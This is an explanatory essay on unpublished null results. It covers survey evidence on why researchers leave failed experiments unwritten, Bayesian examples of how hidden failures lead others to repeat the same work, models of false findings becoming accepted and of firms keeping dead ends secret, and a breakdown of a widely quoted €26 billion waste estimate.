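The chance of testing a real effect and finding it is 0.75 × 0.25, and the chance of a false positive is 0.25 × 0.05. Together they make 0.2, so a test gives a null result with probability 0.8. If each study consists of five independent tests, about 33% of studies (0.8⁵) should find nothing significant, yet fewer than 2% of abstracts report only null results. From these figures, Briggs and colleagues estimate that a study with five null results has about a 4% chance of appearing in print with any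 of them in its abstract. They assume that a study with at least one significant result always gets published and mentions one in its abstract.

The 4% depends heavily on the assumed power. If power were 50%, the same calculation would give about 19%. If it were 80%, a level researchers often aim for, fewer than 1% of studies would get five null results out of five, and no filter would be needed to explain why so few abstracts report only null results. The estimate at 25% power would also fall to about 0.5% if a study's five tests were so closely related that they amounted to one. Briggs and colleagues regard even 50% power as implausibly high for political science. If they are right, a strong filter must exist, but how strong it is remains much less certain.

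Researchers can also publish a failed study in a form that hides the failure. They can put a null result in a table and leave it out of the abstract, try different analyses until one gives a significant result, or build the paper around a side finding that happened to work. Briggs and colleagues say their data cannot separate these possibilities from studies that never appeared, so the 4% does not mean that 96% of failed political science studies are unpublished.

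The share of statistical articles with only null results in the abstract was 1.8% in 2010–2014 and almost the same, 1.7%, in 2020–2024. It was higher among experiments (3.1%) and preregistered studies (6.3%). Survey experimenters may well have become more willing to write up failures, as Moniz and colleagues found, but they are a small part of political science, and any change among them has not been visible in the discipline as a whole.

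### Why the counts disagree

Suppose an economist registers a trial with ten hypotheses and later publishes a paper that gives results for five. Three of those results are null and two are significant. The abstract mentions only one result, a significant one.

This trial can be described accurately in three different ways. Leight and colleagues, who count studies, would record it as reported. Hoces de la Guardia and colleagues, who count hypotheses, would record half of its results as missing and 60% of the available ones as null. Briggs and colleagues would classify the paper, based on its abstract, as reporting only significant results.

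Most registered trials in economics have a paper, and most of the available results are null. But Leight and colleagues found that 71% of the abstracts they checked mentioned no null result for a registered main outcome. Someone who reads only abstracts would therefore overestimate how often economists' experiments work.

But part of the disagreement is real. A typical TESS experiment tests a small number of ideas in one survey, so if the main idea fails, there may be little left to write about. The economics trials had a median of nine hypotheses each, and most took place in low- and middle-income countries, where fieldwork can take years. A team that has spent that long on a trial will usually find something to publish, and the null results can go into the same paper. That would help explain why null results are common in economics papers and why so few TESS null results became papers,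 although none of these studies tested this explanation.

### Large drawers and biased drawers

Many studies can go unreported without failures being overrepresented among them, as when fires destroy notebooks at random. The counts above let us roughly compare the number of unreported studies with the bias toward failures.

| | Null results missing | Significant results missing | What counts as reported |
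| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TESS, 2002–2012 (Franco and colleagues) | 79% | 38% | Publication |
| TESS, 2012–2018 (Moniz and colleagues) | 54% | 25% | Publication |
| Parent programmes, test scores (Bergman and Chowanajin) | 25% | 13% | Any written report |
| Economics hypotheses (Hoces de la Guardia and colleagues) | about 58% | about 58% | Any public result |

The economics row is based on the assumption that null and significant results are equally likely to be missing. For the earlier TESS experiments, "significant" means results classed as "strong". The rows also differ in what they count, so small differences between them mean little.

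The difference between null and significant results in each row is the bias, which matters most for judging whether a published effect is real. For planning an experiment, the share of null results that are missing is more useful, because it is the chance that a search would miss an earlier failure. By that measure, the economics trials, which show no clear bias, do about as badly as the later TESS experiments, where the bias was 30 points. If every test were finished, about 64 of every 100 economics hypotheses would have a null result. A search could find about 27 of those results, and the other 37 either can't be found or belong to tests that nobody finished.

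When successes go unreported as often as failures, researchers can waste time repeating both. Even if failures are more likely to go unreported, this can be fairly harmless to people planning experiments when few studies are missing. In the parent trials, researchers were less likely to write up null results for test scores, but three quarters of those results could still be found.

All of these lists come from the social sciences, and a study generally got onto one because somebody had described it to a funder or registry, or had written it up. An idea that a researcher tries for a week and then drops is unlikely to appear on one, and nobody knows how many such ideas there are.

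## Why do researchers leave failed experiments unpublished?

Researchers can give up on an experiment before finishing it, before writing it up, before sending it to a journal, or after a journal rejects it. In *Finding the Missing Science*, Cooper, DeNeve and Charlton (1997) asked psychologists at an American university what had happened to 159 studies that their department's ethics committee had approved between 1986 and 1988.

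| Where the study ended | Number of studies |
| --- | --- |
| Never started | 4 |
| Stopped during data collection | 4 |
| Data collected but never analysed | 30 |
| Analysed but never written up | 16 |
| Written up but not prepared for publication | 50 |
| Submitted, then withdrawn | 9 |
| Published, or still under revision | 46 |

Journals had rejected only six of the 113 studies in the first six rows. Nearly all the rest stayed unpublished because of something the researchers did or did not do.

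Lishner's *Sorting the File Drawer* (2021) classifies reasons for non-publication by whether they depend on the study's results and whether the decision belongs to the researcher or to reviewers and editors. Leaving the 30 unanalysed data sets unpublished was a researcher's decision, and it did not depend on the results because nobody knew them. Undergraduates had collected 27 of these data sets for class projects. Such reasons can still lead to repeated work, although Lishner argues that they leave less room for motivated reasoning.

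### Stopping early and never writing up

Stopping a failing experiment saves the remaining time and money for an idea that may work, and the researcher loses little because half an experiment rarely makes a paper. In Cooper's survey, only four studies stopped during data collection, and in two of those the researchers said that early results were uninteresting or not significant. But the survey covered mostly cheap studies without outside funding, and it included only those with ethics approval, so it missed any that the psychologists had dropped earlier.

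Once the data are in, the main work left is writing the paper. Song, Loke and Hooper (2014), in *Why Are Medical and Health-Related Studies Not Being Published?*, collected 54 surveys that asked researchers, mostly in medicine, about their unpublished studies. In the median survey, researchers had never submitted 85% of their unpublished studies to a journal. Song and colleagues find this surprising, since researchers are under pressure to publish as much as they can. Part of the explanation is that a researcher with several unfinished projects has to choose which to write up. A null result can take as long to write up as a success, and it is less likely to reach a prestigious journal, where publishing helps a career most.

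Telling a colleague about the failure is much cheaper. Between November 2024 and January 2025 the publisher Springer Nature surveyed 11,069 researchers, of whom 53% had worked on a project with solely or mostly null results. According to its chapter *Current practices in sharing null results* (2025), 68% of researchers with null results had shared them, or tried to, outside their own group. Only 30% had submitted a paper based on them to a journal. About a third had told individual researchers and about a third had presented the results at a conference, while 6% had posted a preprint. (These are shares of 7,057 people, which is 64% of the sample and not 53%. The chapter leaves the difference unexplained.)

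When researchers share failed experiments informally, the results often reach only people who know them or were present. Informal sharing also lets researchers choose who hears about a failure, which matters to those who would rather not help a competitor.

### Expecting rejection

Springer Nature also asked about concerns over publishing null results in journals. It put the question to 1,489 researchers who had null results and thought it important to share them, but had never tried. *Challenges in publishing null results in a journal* reports that 69% thought journals were unlikely to accept null results, 52% did not know which journals to try, and 37% had not known that journal publication was possible. Smaller groups expected few citations (35%), saw no incentive (32%), had reluctant co-authors (25%) or worried that their peers would think less of them (21%). Only 20% said publishing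 would take too much time.

Springer Nature recruited the survey's respondents through its own websites, mailing lists and social media, and researchers with strong feelings about null results were probably more likely to answer. The company also has an interest in the answer, because a publisher gains if researchers submit more papers, and in the foreword to the full report, *The state of null results*, it presents itself as committed to communicating research whatever the outcome. The percentages are better evidence of which worries are common than of how common they are among researchers in general.

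An experiment with economists gives a more controlled measure of what researchers expect. For *The Null Result Penalty* (2022), Chopra, Haaland and colleagues invited 14,087 researchers at 200 leading institutions to judge invented studies loosely based on real papers, and 480 took part. Each read short descriptions of four studies. One described a trial in Texas in which 594 of 1,188 high school graduates, mostly from poorer families, received $8,000 towards college. Some economists read that the money had raised the share completing a degree by 6.6 percentage points, while others read that the increase was 1.1 points, which was not statistically significant. Both versions had the same sample size and the same standard error (the typical size of the chance error in an estimate), 2.9 points.

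On average, the economists gave a null study about a 43% chance of publication in a given journal, compared with 57% for the same study with a significant result. They also rated null studies as less important and 0.37 standard deviations lower in quality, enough to move a study from the middle of the ratings to about the 36th percentile. They expected other researchers to rate null studies even lower. Editors penalised null results about as much as PhD students did, so inexperience does not explain the penalty.

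Some participants saw a p-value in place of the standard error. A *p-value* is the probability of getting a result at least as far from zero if there were no effect, and for the 1.1-point result it was 0.73. Showing p-values lowered the expected chance of publication for null studies by a further 3.7 points, although a difference of that size could be due to chance. It also lowered the studies' perceived quality by a further 0.34 standard deviations, which was a clearer effect. The economists could have worked out the standard error from the p-value and the estimate, so they had no reason to think worse of the study.

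Part of the penalty may still be reasonable, because the trial's null result is not very informative. By the usual 95% standard, the 1.1-point estimate is compatible with any true effect from about −4.6 to 6.8 points. That range includes the 6.6-point effect that the other economists read about, whereas the same range around the 6.6-point estimate excludes zero. A trial this precise would detect a true effect of 6.6 points only about 62% of the time.

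That defence does not apply to a second experiment by Chopra and colleagues, in which 95 graduate students and early-career economists rated how precisely each study had measured its effect. They rated the versions with null results 1.27 standard deviations less precise, although the standard errors were identical. They seem to have taken a non-significant result as a sign of poor measurement.

Chopra and colleagues also told some participants what experts had predicted. If the experts had expected an effect, a null result lost a further 6.3 points of expected publishability. If they had expected no effect, the forecast made no clear difference, though the gap between these two cases could be due to chance. The extra penalty is unfortunate because other people are more likely to try an experiment that experts expect to succeed, and a null result could save them from repeating it.

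Only 3.4% of the invited economists took part in the main experiment, and they predicted whether hypothetical papers would be published. Their answers cannot show how journals behave, but a researcher who expects rejection might not submit a paper even if that expectation is wrong.

### What happens after submission

The expectation of rejection looks too pessimistic. Of the 2,119 researchers in the Springer Nature survey who had submitted a paper based solely or mostly on null results, 58% said a journal had accepted their most recent one, and 37% reported a rejection. The survey did not cover acceptance of positive results, but Moniz and colleagues compared null and positive results from survey experiments and found almost no difference in acceptance. In both studies, though, researchers had probably submitted their better null results.

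A rejected paper can still be published elsewhere. Song and colleagues cite a study in which 76% of papers rejected by a leading journal of bone and joint surgery appeared in other journals within five years. In the surveys they collected, researchers blamed rejection for a median of 6% of unpublished studies and fear of rejection for 12%.

Persisting can take years, though, and the published paper may still go unnoticed. A Danish medical researcher told Springer Nature about doing six months of extra work for a journal that then rejected the paper, and spending two more years submitting it to 11 others. The paper was accepted only after the team made it sound less negative. An American physicist had to try four journals, whereas a positive result usually needs only one. Colleagues did not notice the paper in the fourth-choice journal, and the idea it disproved is still "continually described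 as plausible but untested".

Publishing null results can also harm researchers. Of 1,228 who had done so in a journal, 20% reported some harm. The most common complaints were that peers viewed them negatively (8%), that they felt like a failure (7%) and that it hurt their career (6%). An American physics professor reported losing a grant after showing that a famous group's method was unreliable in some cases. However, 72% reported some benefit, such as a new collaboration or a better method. These figures cover only researchers who published, and those with the most to lose may have chosen not to.

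### Lack of time or lack of interest?

The ecologist Jeremy Fox doubts that fear of rejection by journals explains so much of the unpublished work. In *What if publication bias isn't that?* (Dynamic Ecology, 2026), he describes a 2003 study by Julia Koricheva, who asked people who had written PhD theses in ecology in Finland and Sweden why some of their chapters had never been published. Most said they had lacked the time or moved on to other topics, and hardly any mentioned a lack of significant results.

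Fox also describes a survey of experimentalists in social science, published in the journal *Synthese* in 2026. The respondents had dropped most of their unpublished projects during early data analysis, mainly because they lacked time. Other common reasons were that the results seemed uninteresting or needed follow-up experiments. When a project had been submitted to a journal but never published, they never gave a lack of significant results as the reason.

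The surveys collected by Song and colleagues also suggest that researchers leave studies unpublished for lack of time. The table gives the median share of unpublished studies for which researchers named each reason, and applies Lishner's question about results to each reason.

| Reason | Median share | Does it depend on the result? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lack of time or low priority | 33% | Unclear |
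| Result unimportant or negative | 12% | Yes |
| Fear of rejection | 12% | Often |
| Poor quality or design | 11% | Not necessarily |
| Trouble with authors or co-authors | 10% | Usually not |
| Rejection by a journal | 6% | Unclear |

Lack of time ranks first in Song's review but only ninth among the 14 concerns in the Springer Nature survey, probably because the questions differed. Springer Nature asked what worried people about publishing null results in journals, so their answers focused on journals. It also asked only people who thought sharing null results was important, which excluded anyone who found their own too uninteresting to publish. Most of the surveys in Song's review asked why particular studies had not been published, regardless of their results.

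The first row of the table is hard to interpret. A researcher who answers "low priority" may have been too busy to write up anything, or may have been someone who would have made time for a better result. "Uninteresting" may likewise mean "null". Asking researchers for their reasons cannot settle this, because they may not know, or may not want to say, how much the result influenced them. Settling it requires comparing their reasons with their results.

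Cooper and colleagues recorded psychologists' reasons for not submitting studies, along with the studies' results. The psychologists had analysed but not submitted 66 studies. They gave a lack of significant results as a reason for only 16 of them, although at least 43 had no significant result. They had submitted 74% of their studies with significant results for publication, but only two of the 45 others (4%). If lack of time were the whole explanation, they should have dropped both kinds at similar rates.

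Class projects do not explain the gap. The researchers gave "class project only" as a reason for 15 of the unsubmitted studies. Even if all 15 had null results, leaving them out would raise the submission rate for null results only to two in 30, or 7%.

Complaints about quality may also have depended on the results. The psychologists cited design or operational problems for eight of the 16 studies they analysed but never wrote up. They gave another reason for all eight, and for seven of them it was that the results were not significant, not interesting or both. Some of these studies were no doubt flawed, but people look harder for flaws when an experiment disappoints them.

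The same comparison supports Fox in the case of the ecology theses. Koricheva found that non-significant results were no more common in the unpublished chapters than in the published ones, so lack of time seems to have been the real reason. This may be because students have to write up a thesis chapter whatever their results, whereas many null results elsewhere are never written up. That cannot be the full explanation, because at least 27 of the null studies in Cooper's survey had a written summary and still went no further. The ecologists may instead have had to publish their null results in less prestigious journals. In *Why do ecologists aim to get positive results?*, Martínez–Abraín cites Koricheva's study as evidence that negative results are hard to publish in high-impact journals.

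The *Synthese* survey is harder to interpret because, as Dynamic Ecology describes it, the experimentalists gave their reasons but nobody compared the results of published and unpublished projects. They also dropped most projects during early data analysis, when researchers first see how an experiment is turning out. If they dropped a project at that stage for lack of time, the result may have influenced the decision.

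Time limits how many papers researchers can write, and their results influence which ones they write, strongly in Cooper's psychology department but hardly at all in Koricheva's theses. Fox also concludes from this variation that there is no point in using published studies alone to estimate how many null studies are missing. This would rule out Rosenthal's fail-safe number, which relies on an assumption about what the missing studies found.

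### What the reasons imply for remedies

Researchers who fear rejection need a better chance of acceptance, or better information about their current chance. Chopra and colleagues suggest that journals decide on papers before the results are known, as they do with registered reports, and give referees more guidance on judging null results. Telling researchers where to submit might also help, since only 15% of those in the Springer Nature survey knew of a journal that encouraged null results.

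None of this makes a paper much quicker to write, and researchers who are short of time need the report to take less work or bring a larger reward. Song and colleagues describe Health Technology Assessment, a British funding programme that holds back 10% of a grant until the full report is published and prints the results in its own journal. After 2002, 98% of its funded studies were published. The programme addressed both lack of time and fear of rejection, so we can't tell from this figure which mattered more.

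Paying for help may do less than expected. Hoces de la Guardia and colleagues offered research assistance or money to 88 teams of economists, and only 14 expressed interest. The offer added nothing to the effect of the filled-in form, which saved the teams some work and showed them that somebody wanted to know what they had found.

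## How does a hidden failure lead others to repeat it?

When a group doesn't publish a failed experiment, later groups with the same idea end up repeating it. An example with made-up numbers shows how much one report can save them.

Five groups come across the same idea one after another, and each gives it a 30% chance of being right. A test costs 1, which could stand for a month of work. Finding a real effect is worth 10, and a false positive is worth nothing. The test has a power of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5%. For the first group, the expected return is 0.3 × 0.8 × 10 = 2.4, well above the cost. In general, testing pays as long as

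belief × 0.8 × 10 > 1

which means as long as a group gives the idea more than a 12.5% chance.

The first group gets a null result and reports it. The other four can revise their belief with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. It is simplest in *odds*, the probability that the idea is right divided by the probability that it is wrong:

odds after a failure = prior odds × (1 − power) / (1 − false-positive rate)

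A test of a right idea gives a null result 20% of the time, and a test of a wrong one does so 95% of the time. After a null result, the odds that the idea is right therefore fall from 0.43 (0.3/0.7) to 0.09 (0.43 × 0.20/0.95), a probability of about 8%. A second test would now return 0.66 on average, less than its cost of 1, so the other groups stop.

If the first group doesn't report its null result, the second still puts the probability at 30% and runs the test. If the second also gets a null result and doesn't report it, the third does the same. Unless a group gets a significant result, all five run the test, and the last four needlessly repeat the first group's work. If a published success also ends the search, the groups run about 3.5 tests on average when they hide failures and exactly one when they report them.

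Reporting has a drawback, because 8% of these failures are real effects that the first group missed, and nobody will find them if the other groups stop testing. Each avoided test therefore saves 0.34 on average rather than the full 1. If the effect were worth 20, testing would be worthwhile whenever the chance of a real effect was above 6.25%, so the second group should go ahead even after hearing of the failure. It would then be replicating deliberately and could use a larger sample or a different method.

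The example also relies on timing. If all five groups start in the same month, even a prompt report comes too late for them.

### Weak tests and popular ideas

The saving depends heavily on the power of the failed test. The table shows what probability a group that started at 30% should assign after one or more reported failures.

| Reported failures | Belief if each test had 80% power | Belief if each test had 30% power |
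| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 8% | 24% |
| 2 | 2% | 19% |
| 3 | 0.4% | 15% |
| 4 | 0.1% | 11% |

After one failed experiment with 30% power, a group with a better test should still run it. It takes four such failures to bring belief in the effect below 12.5%. Failures in low-powered experiments therefore prevent little repetition unless several are on record and other researchers can find them all.

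By these numbers nobody should run the weak test, since its expected return is 0.3 × 0.3 × 10 = 0.9, less than the 1 it takes to run. But researchers may overestimate the power of their tests, which Briggs and colleagues took to average 25% in political science. A badly run test has the same problem, so readers who suspect a mistake should treat the power as lower than the paper claims. A report therefore needs enough detail about the method for readers to judge.

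Popular ideas also take more failures to stop. If the groups had started out thinking the idea had a 50% chance of being true, one failure at 80% power would lower that to 17%, and they would keep testing. A second would lower it to 4%. Yet the economists surveyed by Chopra and colleagues thought a null result was harder to publish when experts had expected an effect, so failures may be least likely to be published when the most are needed to change people's minds.

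### How repeated silence produces a false positive

If enough groups repeat a test, unpublished failures can make researchers more confident in a wrong idea, rather than just leaving their beliefs unchanged. When the idea is wrong and each test has a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance that at least one group gets one is 23% with five groups (1 − 0.95⁵) and 64% with twenty. That group doesn't know about the others and publishes its result in good faith.

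A significant result is 16 times as likely if the idea is right (80%) as if it is wrong (5%). A reader who takes the paper at face value therefore multiplies the odds that the idea is right by 16, which raises the probability from 30% to 87%. If four groups had already reported null results, the probability after reading the same paper would be about 1%.

The 87% is too high even before anyone checks the finding. If groups test the same idea until one gets a significant result, the published finding is right about 65% of the time with five groups and 40% with twenty. Readers can't correct for this without knowing how many groups tried.

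Sterling described this route to false findings in 1959. It also causes more repetition, because a published success attracts groups that want to build on the idea and groups that would never have tried it when belief in it was 30%. It would take three reported null results to bring belief back down from 87% to below 12.5%. If the new groups also leave their failures unpublished, belief stays at 87%.

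### How a false claim becomes accepted

*Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* (Nissen, Magidson and colleagues, 2016) models what happens when this goes on for a long time. In the model, researchers test a claim repeatedly, and readers revise their belief after each published result, using the same rule as in the example. Testing stops when belief is high enough for the field to treat the claim as fact (*canonization*) or low enough for the field to reject it. Positive results always appear in print, but null results only sometimes do, and readers do not allow for the missing ones.

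If a false claim is tested 100 times, with 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate, about five tests come out positive and 95 null. Each published positive multiplies readers' odds that the claim is true by 16, and each published null divides them by 4.75. If all 100 results are published, the nulls far outweigh the positives. If all five positives but only five of the nulls are published, the odds rise by a factor of about 430. When fewer than about nine nulls are published, or roughly one in ten, the published papers on average make readers more confident in the false claim.

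In the same model, suppose confidence in a claim starts at 50% and the claim is settled when confidence reaches 99.9% or 0.1%. If researchers publish everything, they need about six experiments on average to reject a false claim. If they publish one null result in twenty, they run roughly a hundred experiments, and the field accepts the false claim about nine times in ten. Real researchers would probably give up long before that, and Nissen and colleagues acknowledge that many false claims may be dropped when people lose interest.

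Lower statistical power makes it harder to reject false claims. Nissen and colleagues find that with 60% power and the same strict standard of proof, a false claim is likely to become accepted unless null results are at least 20% as likely to be published as positive ones.

Survey experiments look fairly safe by this measure. In the earlier TESS data, null results were about a third as likely as strong ones to be published, and in the later data about 60% as likely. Antidepressant trials are closer to the break-even rate. Nissen and colleagues cite an analysis by Turner and colleagues (2008) of studies registered with the American drug regulator, in which 37 of 38 positive studies were published as positive but only three of 24 negative ones were published as negative. Another five negative studies were published as positive, which is worse for readers than if they had gone unpublished. Political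 science may be well below the break-even rate. If the field's average power is 25%, that rate rises to about 36%, far above the 4% publication rate that Briggs and colleagues estimated for studies with only null results. Their estimate depends on the same assumption about power.

Demanding more evidence before accepting a claim helps only if the average published paper moves readers toward the truth, in which case reading more papers reduces the effect of chance. Otherwise, more papers make readers more certain of the error. In the model, when the false-positive rate is 25% and fewer than about 30% of null results are published, stricter standards make readers more likely to accept a false claim.

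A false-positive rate that high is possible even where papers report 5%, because researchers can try several analyses and report the one that gives a positive result. In the example of the five groups, that rate would raise the chance of at least one false positive from 23% to 76%.

A field can still correct a false claim, because a null result becomes more surprising, and so easier to publish, once most people believe the claim. In evolutionary ecology, the first papers on body symmetry all reported strong links with attractiveness or mating success, and papers that found no link became common only later. When Nissen and colleagues let the publication rate of null results rise with belief, readers in the model accepted far fewer false claims. This protects the literature more than researchers' time, since the failures are published only after the claim has attracted a following.

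The model also leaves out some ways that fields correct themselves. If an effect could go in either direction, false positives will point both ways, and anyone reviewing the literature should notice. An accepted claim may also conflict with other findings, prompting someone to re-examine it. Nissen and colleagues limit their conclusions to modest facts that rest on one or two dozen studies. They exclude questions such as whether smoking causes cancer, where well-funded opponents have looked hard for flaws and the evidence is vast.

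An invalid finding does comparatively little harm if everybody ignores it, but once accepted it can lead to repeated work, because people plan research around what they take to be settled. *A Social Psychological Model of Scientific Practices* cites the belief that stress causes ulcers as an error that became received wisdom, and notes that such errors can absorb massive effort and large amounts of grant money.

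### Why a firm keeps a dead end secret

Unlike the groups in these examples, firms in a race can gain from each other's mistakes. *The Role of Information in Competitive Experimentation* (Akcigit and Liu, 2011) describes the search for a new drug, using figures from the American drug industry's trade association. A company tries 5,000 to 10,000 compounds against a protein involved in a disease. About 250 reach preclinical testing, which includes tests on animals, and about five reach trials in people. The company keeps the early rejects in a private database that a competitor working on the same protein cannot see.

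*The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition* (Akcigit and Liu, 2016), the published version of their model, has two firms and two lines of research. The risky line may lead to a very valuable drug or to a dead end, and a firm finds out which only by working on it. The safe line is sure to give a smaller prize eventually. On each line, the first firm to succeed takes the whole prize. Each firm can see when its rival succeeds, because the rival takes out a patent, but it cannot see which line the rival is working on or whether the rival has hit a dead end. One firm is stronger, meaning it gets results faster.

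Both firms start on the risky line because it is worth more on average. Suppose the weak firm discovers that the risky line is a dead end. It moves to the safe line and has to decide whether to tell its rival. If it does, the strong firm will move to the safe line too and probably succeed there first. If it keeps quiet, it has the safe line to itself until the strong firm discovers the dead end on its own.

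In the 2013 working paper, Akcigit and Liu choose numbers to fit the drug industry. The risky line has a one in six chance of being good, and a success on it is worth $1.4 billion. The safe prize is worth $87 million, or $24 million after the expected cost of the research. By their formulas, both firms do better by not reporting a dead end. The weak firm can expect about $6.6 million from the safe line if it reports the dead end and $11.1 million if it does not. For the strong firm, early in the race, the figures are about $16.4 million and $20.8 million.

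### Why the rival carries on, and then stops too early

The rival is not completely in the dark. It knows that a success would have produced a patent, so a long silence suggests that the other firm may have found a dead end and left. A firm that has seen nothing after *t* months should believe that the risky line is good with probability

prior / (1 + (1 − prior) × rival's speed × t)

where speed is the chance per month that the rival gets a result. The strong firm's speed is 6.5%. After 36 months of silence, the weak firm's belief has therefore fallen from 16.7% to 0.167 / (1 + 0.833 × 0.065 × 36), or about 5.7%.

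That is a large fall, but it happens slowly, and 5.7% of $1.4 billion is still about $80 million. Until then the weak firm does better by staying, even though the strong firm may have known for two years that the line is a dead end. The strong firm has less reason to leave, because a slow rival's silence is weaker evidence. Its belief is still about 9% after 36 months, and in the model it continues until it gets a result. When a firm repeats a dead end that its rival has already found, it spends an average of 9.6 months on it if it is the weak firm and 11.4 months if it is the strong one.

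At 36 months the weak firm switches to the safe line, which is now worth as much to it as the risky one. It switches even if the strong firm has found nothing and the risky line is good. This is the second kind of loss in the model, and it happens only because dead ends are secret. If firms shared them, a firm that heard nothing would know its rival was still looking. Good and bad news arrive at the same speed in the model, so it would have no reason to doubt the risky line, and both firms would stay on that line until one of them had an answer.

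In Akcigit and Liu's simulations, the two firms together spend 14.9 years and $499 million on risky research for each successful drug, compared with 11 years and $382 million if they share dead ends. Secrecy reduces the value the firms could have created together by 12% to 13%, nearly all of it through repeated dead ends. Early switching accounts for very little, although Akcigit and Liu warn that it would matter more if they counted the patients who wait longer for a drug.

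The loss is still 12% when the safe prize is worth only $1 more than it costs to win, which Akcigit and Liu find striking. A firm that gains so little from secrecy would presumably give it up for a small favour or out of goodwill. The result is still useful as evidence that the amount of waste depends little on how much the silent firm gains. A researcher who never gets round to writing up a failure can cause others as much wasted work as one who hides it on purpose.

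These figures come from a model, not from measurements of how much work firms repeat. Akcigit and Liu chose parameters so that the model roughly matched the known time and cost of developing a drug, and the wasted share follows from the model's assumptions. Their background claim also became much stronger between versions. In 2011 they wrote that most of a drug's cost comes from early failed attempts. In 2013, citing the same industry report, they wrote that most of it comes from firms repeating *each other's* failed attempts.

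### Paying for dead ends

If a firm profits from hiding a dead end, it needs something in return for disclosing it. It cannot easily sell the finding, because a buyer has to see it to check it and then has no reason to pay. Akcigit and Liu therefore propose that two rival firms each deposit money with a neutral third party. The first to report a dead end, with data to prove it, receives a payment from the other's deposit, and both move to the safe line of research.

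The payments have to meet three conditions:

- A firm that finds a dead end must gain more by reporting it at once than by waiting, since waiting gives it extra time alone on the safe line.
- It must also gain more than it would by walking out of the scheme and keeping the secret.
- Before either firm has found anything, each must expect to do at least as well inside the scheme as outside it.

Payments that satisfy all three always exist in the model, because sharing makes the two firms better off in total. They can also be small compared with the loss they prevent. When the safe prize is worth $10 million after costs, paying the weak firm $4.7 million for a report and the strong firm $1.8 million for one is enough to recover $22 million. The weak firm gets more because its report brings a stronger competitor onto the safe line.

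Akcigit and Liu do not present the scheme as practical, since the right payments depend on details that nobody would know in the real world. The scheme also requires firms to prove that a line of research is a dead end. A firm may be able to do this if a compound poisons animals, but a null result from a weak experiment is not proof, and paying for such results would reward people for running cheap, uninformative tests.

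In *Information disclosure in preemption races*, Bobtcheff, Lévy and Mariotti (2025) argue that more disclosure by firms is not always better. They study firms deciding when to invest in a project that may turn out to be bad. Waiting gives each firm more time to spot a problem, but only the first to invest can win. If the firms are alike, publicising bad news brings no overall benefit, because they learn faster but also invest sooner. If some firms disclose more than others, a rule that makes all of them disclose more can make things worse when competition is severe.

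This is a reason for caution about disclosure rules in investment races. It has less bearing on repeated experiments, because firms in this model receive their evidence for free, so there is no duplicated research for disclosure to prevent.

### Do academics behave like these firms?

The assumption that failures stay secret fits academic science better than it fits clinical trials, from which Akcigit and Liu took their chance of success. Bobtcheff and colleagues point out that regulators require companies to report trial results, and that firms often announce when they have ended a project. Rivals seem to use this information. Bobtcheff and colleagues cite Krieger (2021), who found that when one company left a race, others using similar technology became more likely to drop their own projects, even though they now had less competition. Academic scientists rarely know whether someone else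 has given up on an idea.

The motive for secrecy fits academics less well. A firm in the model gains from silence because its rival would otherwise follow it to the next prize. Some researchers are in that position. Akcigit and Liu cite Andrew Wiles, who worked on Fermat's Last Theorem in secret for eight years and published old work every six months so that colleagues would not guess what he was doing. When referees found a mistake in his first proof, he refused to release it in case somebody else used it to complete the proof. But a psychologist whose experiment fails may move to a topic that no rival was going to enter, and would then gain nothing from other people's wasted time. Researchers mostly say they don't publish because they lack time, lose interest or expect rejection.

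Academic researchers also lose less by coming second. Bobtcheff and colleagues cite an estimate by Hill and Stein that molecular biology papers beaten to publication by a rival get only about 20% fewer citations. When the loser keeps that much of the credit, researchers have less to gain from delaying a competitor. Academics can sometimes earn credit for a dead end too, as mathematicians do when they prove that something is impossible.

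Sharing failed attempts can work well when the people involved want it to. In the Polymath Project, started by the mathematician Timothy Gowers, 27 people worked on an unsolved problem in the comments of a blog, where everyone could see which approaches had failed. They solved a more general version of it in 37 days. Akcigit and Liu attribute the speed to nobody having to repeat another person's failed approach. There was no comparison group, so the number of able people working on the problem could also explain the speed.

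The model also assumes that a dead end, once found, is known for certain. This is reasonable for a compound that turns out to be toxic, but most null results in academic science leave some doubt, so hearing about one saves less work than the model predicts.

Finally, each firm knows that it has one rival and how fast that rival works, so it can learn something from the rival's silence. An academic group usually does not know whether anybody has tried its idea before. Unlike the weak firm, it has no reason to give up too early, but it also lacks the growing doubt that eventually leads that firm to abandon a dead end. If four groups have already failed in private, the fifth still starts at 30%.

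## How much research has been repeated because failures were hidden?

Nobody knows how much research has been repeated because failures were hidden, and it would be hard to find out. When two groups run the same failed experiment and neither reports it, there is no published record of the repetition. Even in a field where researchers publish some of their failures, both groups' results will rarely appear. In the TESS survey experiments of 2002 to 2012, authors published 21% of null results. If two groups each had an independent 21% chance of publishing, both papers would appear about 4% of the time (0.21 × 0.21).

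Finding an unpublished failed experiment and a later repeat of it would not prove that the lack of publication caused the repeat, because the second group might have gone ahead even if it had known about the failure.

To measure this repetition well, researchers would need to list a field's experiments before anyone knew the results and follow all of them, including abandoned ones. They would then match the experiments that tested the same thing and ask the later groups what they had heard about the earlier work. The hardest part is working out what those groups would have done with better information. Researchers could show unpublished failures to a random half of the groups about to start similar work, and compare how many in each half went ahead. Large estimates of the waste circulate, although nobody appears to have run such a study.

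### The €26 billion

In Springer Nature's report on its survey of null results, Emery, O'Donnell and Dhand (2025) write that duplicated work has wasted up to €26 billion in Europe because researchers did not know about or could not access existing data or null results. They cite *Cost of not having FAIR research data* (2018), which the consultancy PwC wrote for the European Commission. PwC was estimating the annual cost to Europe of most research data not being findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable (FAIR).

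| What PwC counted | Cost per year |
| --- | --- |
| Storing redundant copies of data | €5.3 billion |
| Researchers' time | €4.5 billion |
| Licence fees | €360 million |
| Double funding | €24.6 million |
| Retracted papers | €4.4 million |
| Rough allowance for everything else | €16 billion |

The first five rows add up to €10.2 billion. PwC could not estimate two more indicators, research across disciplines and economic growth. To get the €16 billion, it noted that Europe's data economy and its research spending were each roughly €300 billion, and borrowed a forecast of the benefits of open data. About 60% of the famous figure therefore comes from an analogy between the data economy and research.

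Storage costs make up over half of the remainder. Researchers keep a dataset in 4.63 places on average, and PwC assumed that better practice would cut that number by a fifth. This saving comes from storing fewer copies of files, not from repeating fewer experiments. The second row covers time spent on tasks such as searching for data, making datasets compatible and reviewing papers. PwC says it also covers activities duplicated between projects, which may include some repeated work, but gives no separate figure for them.

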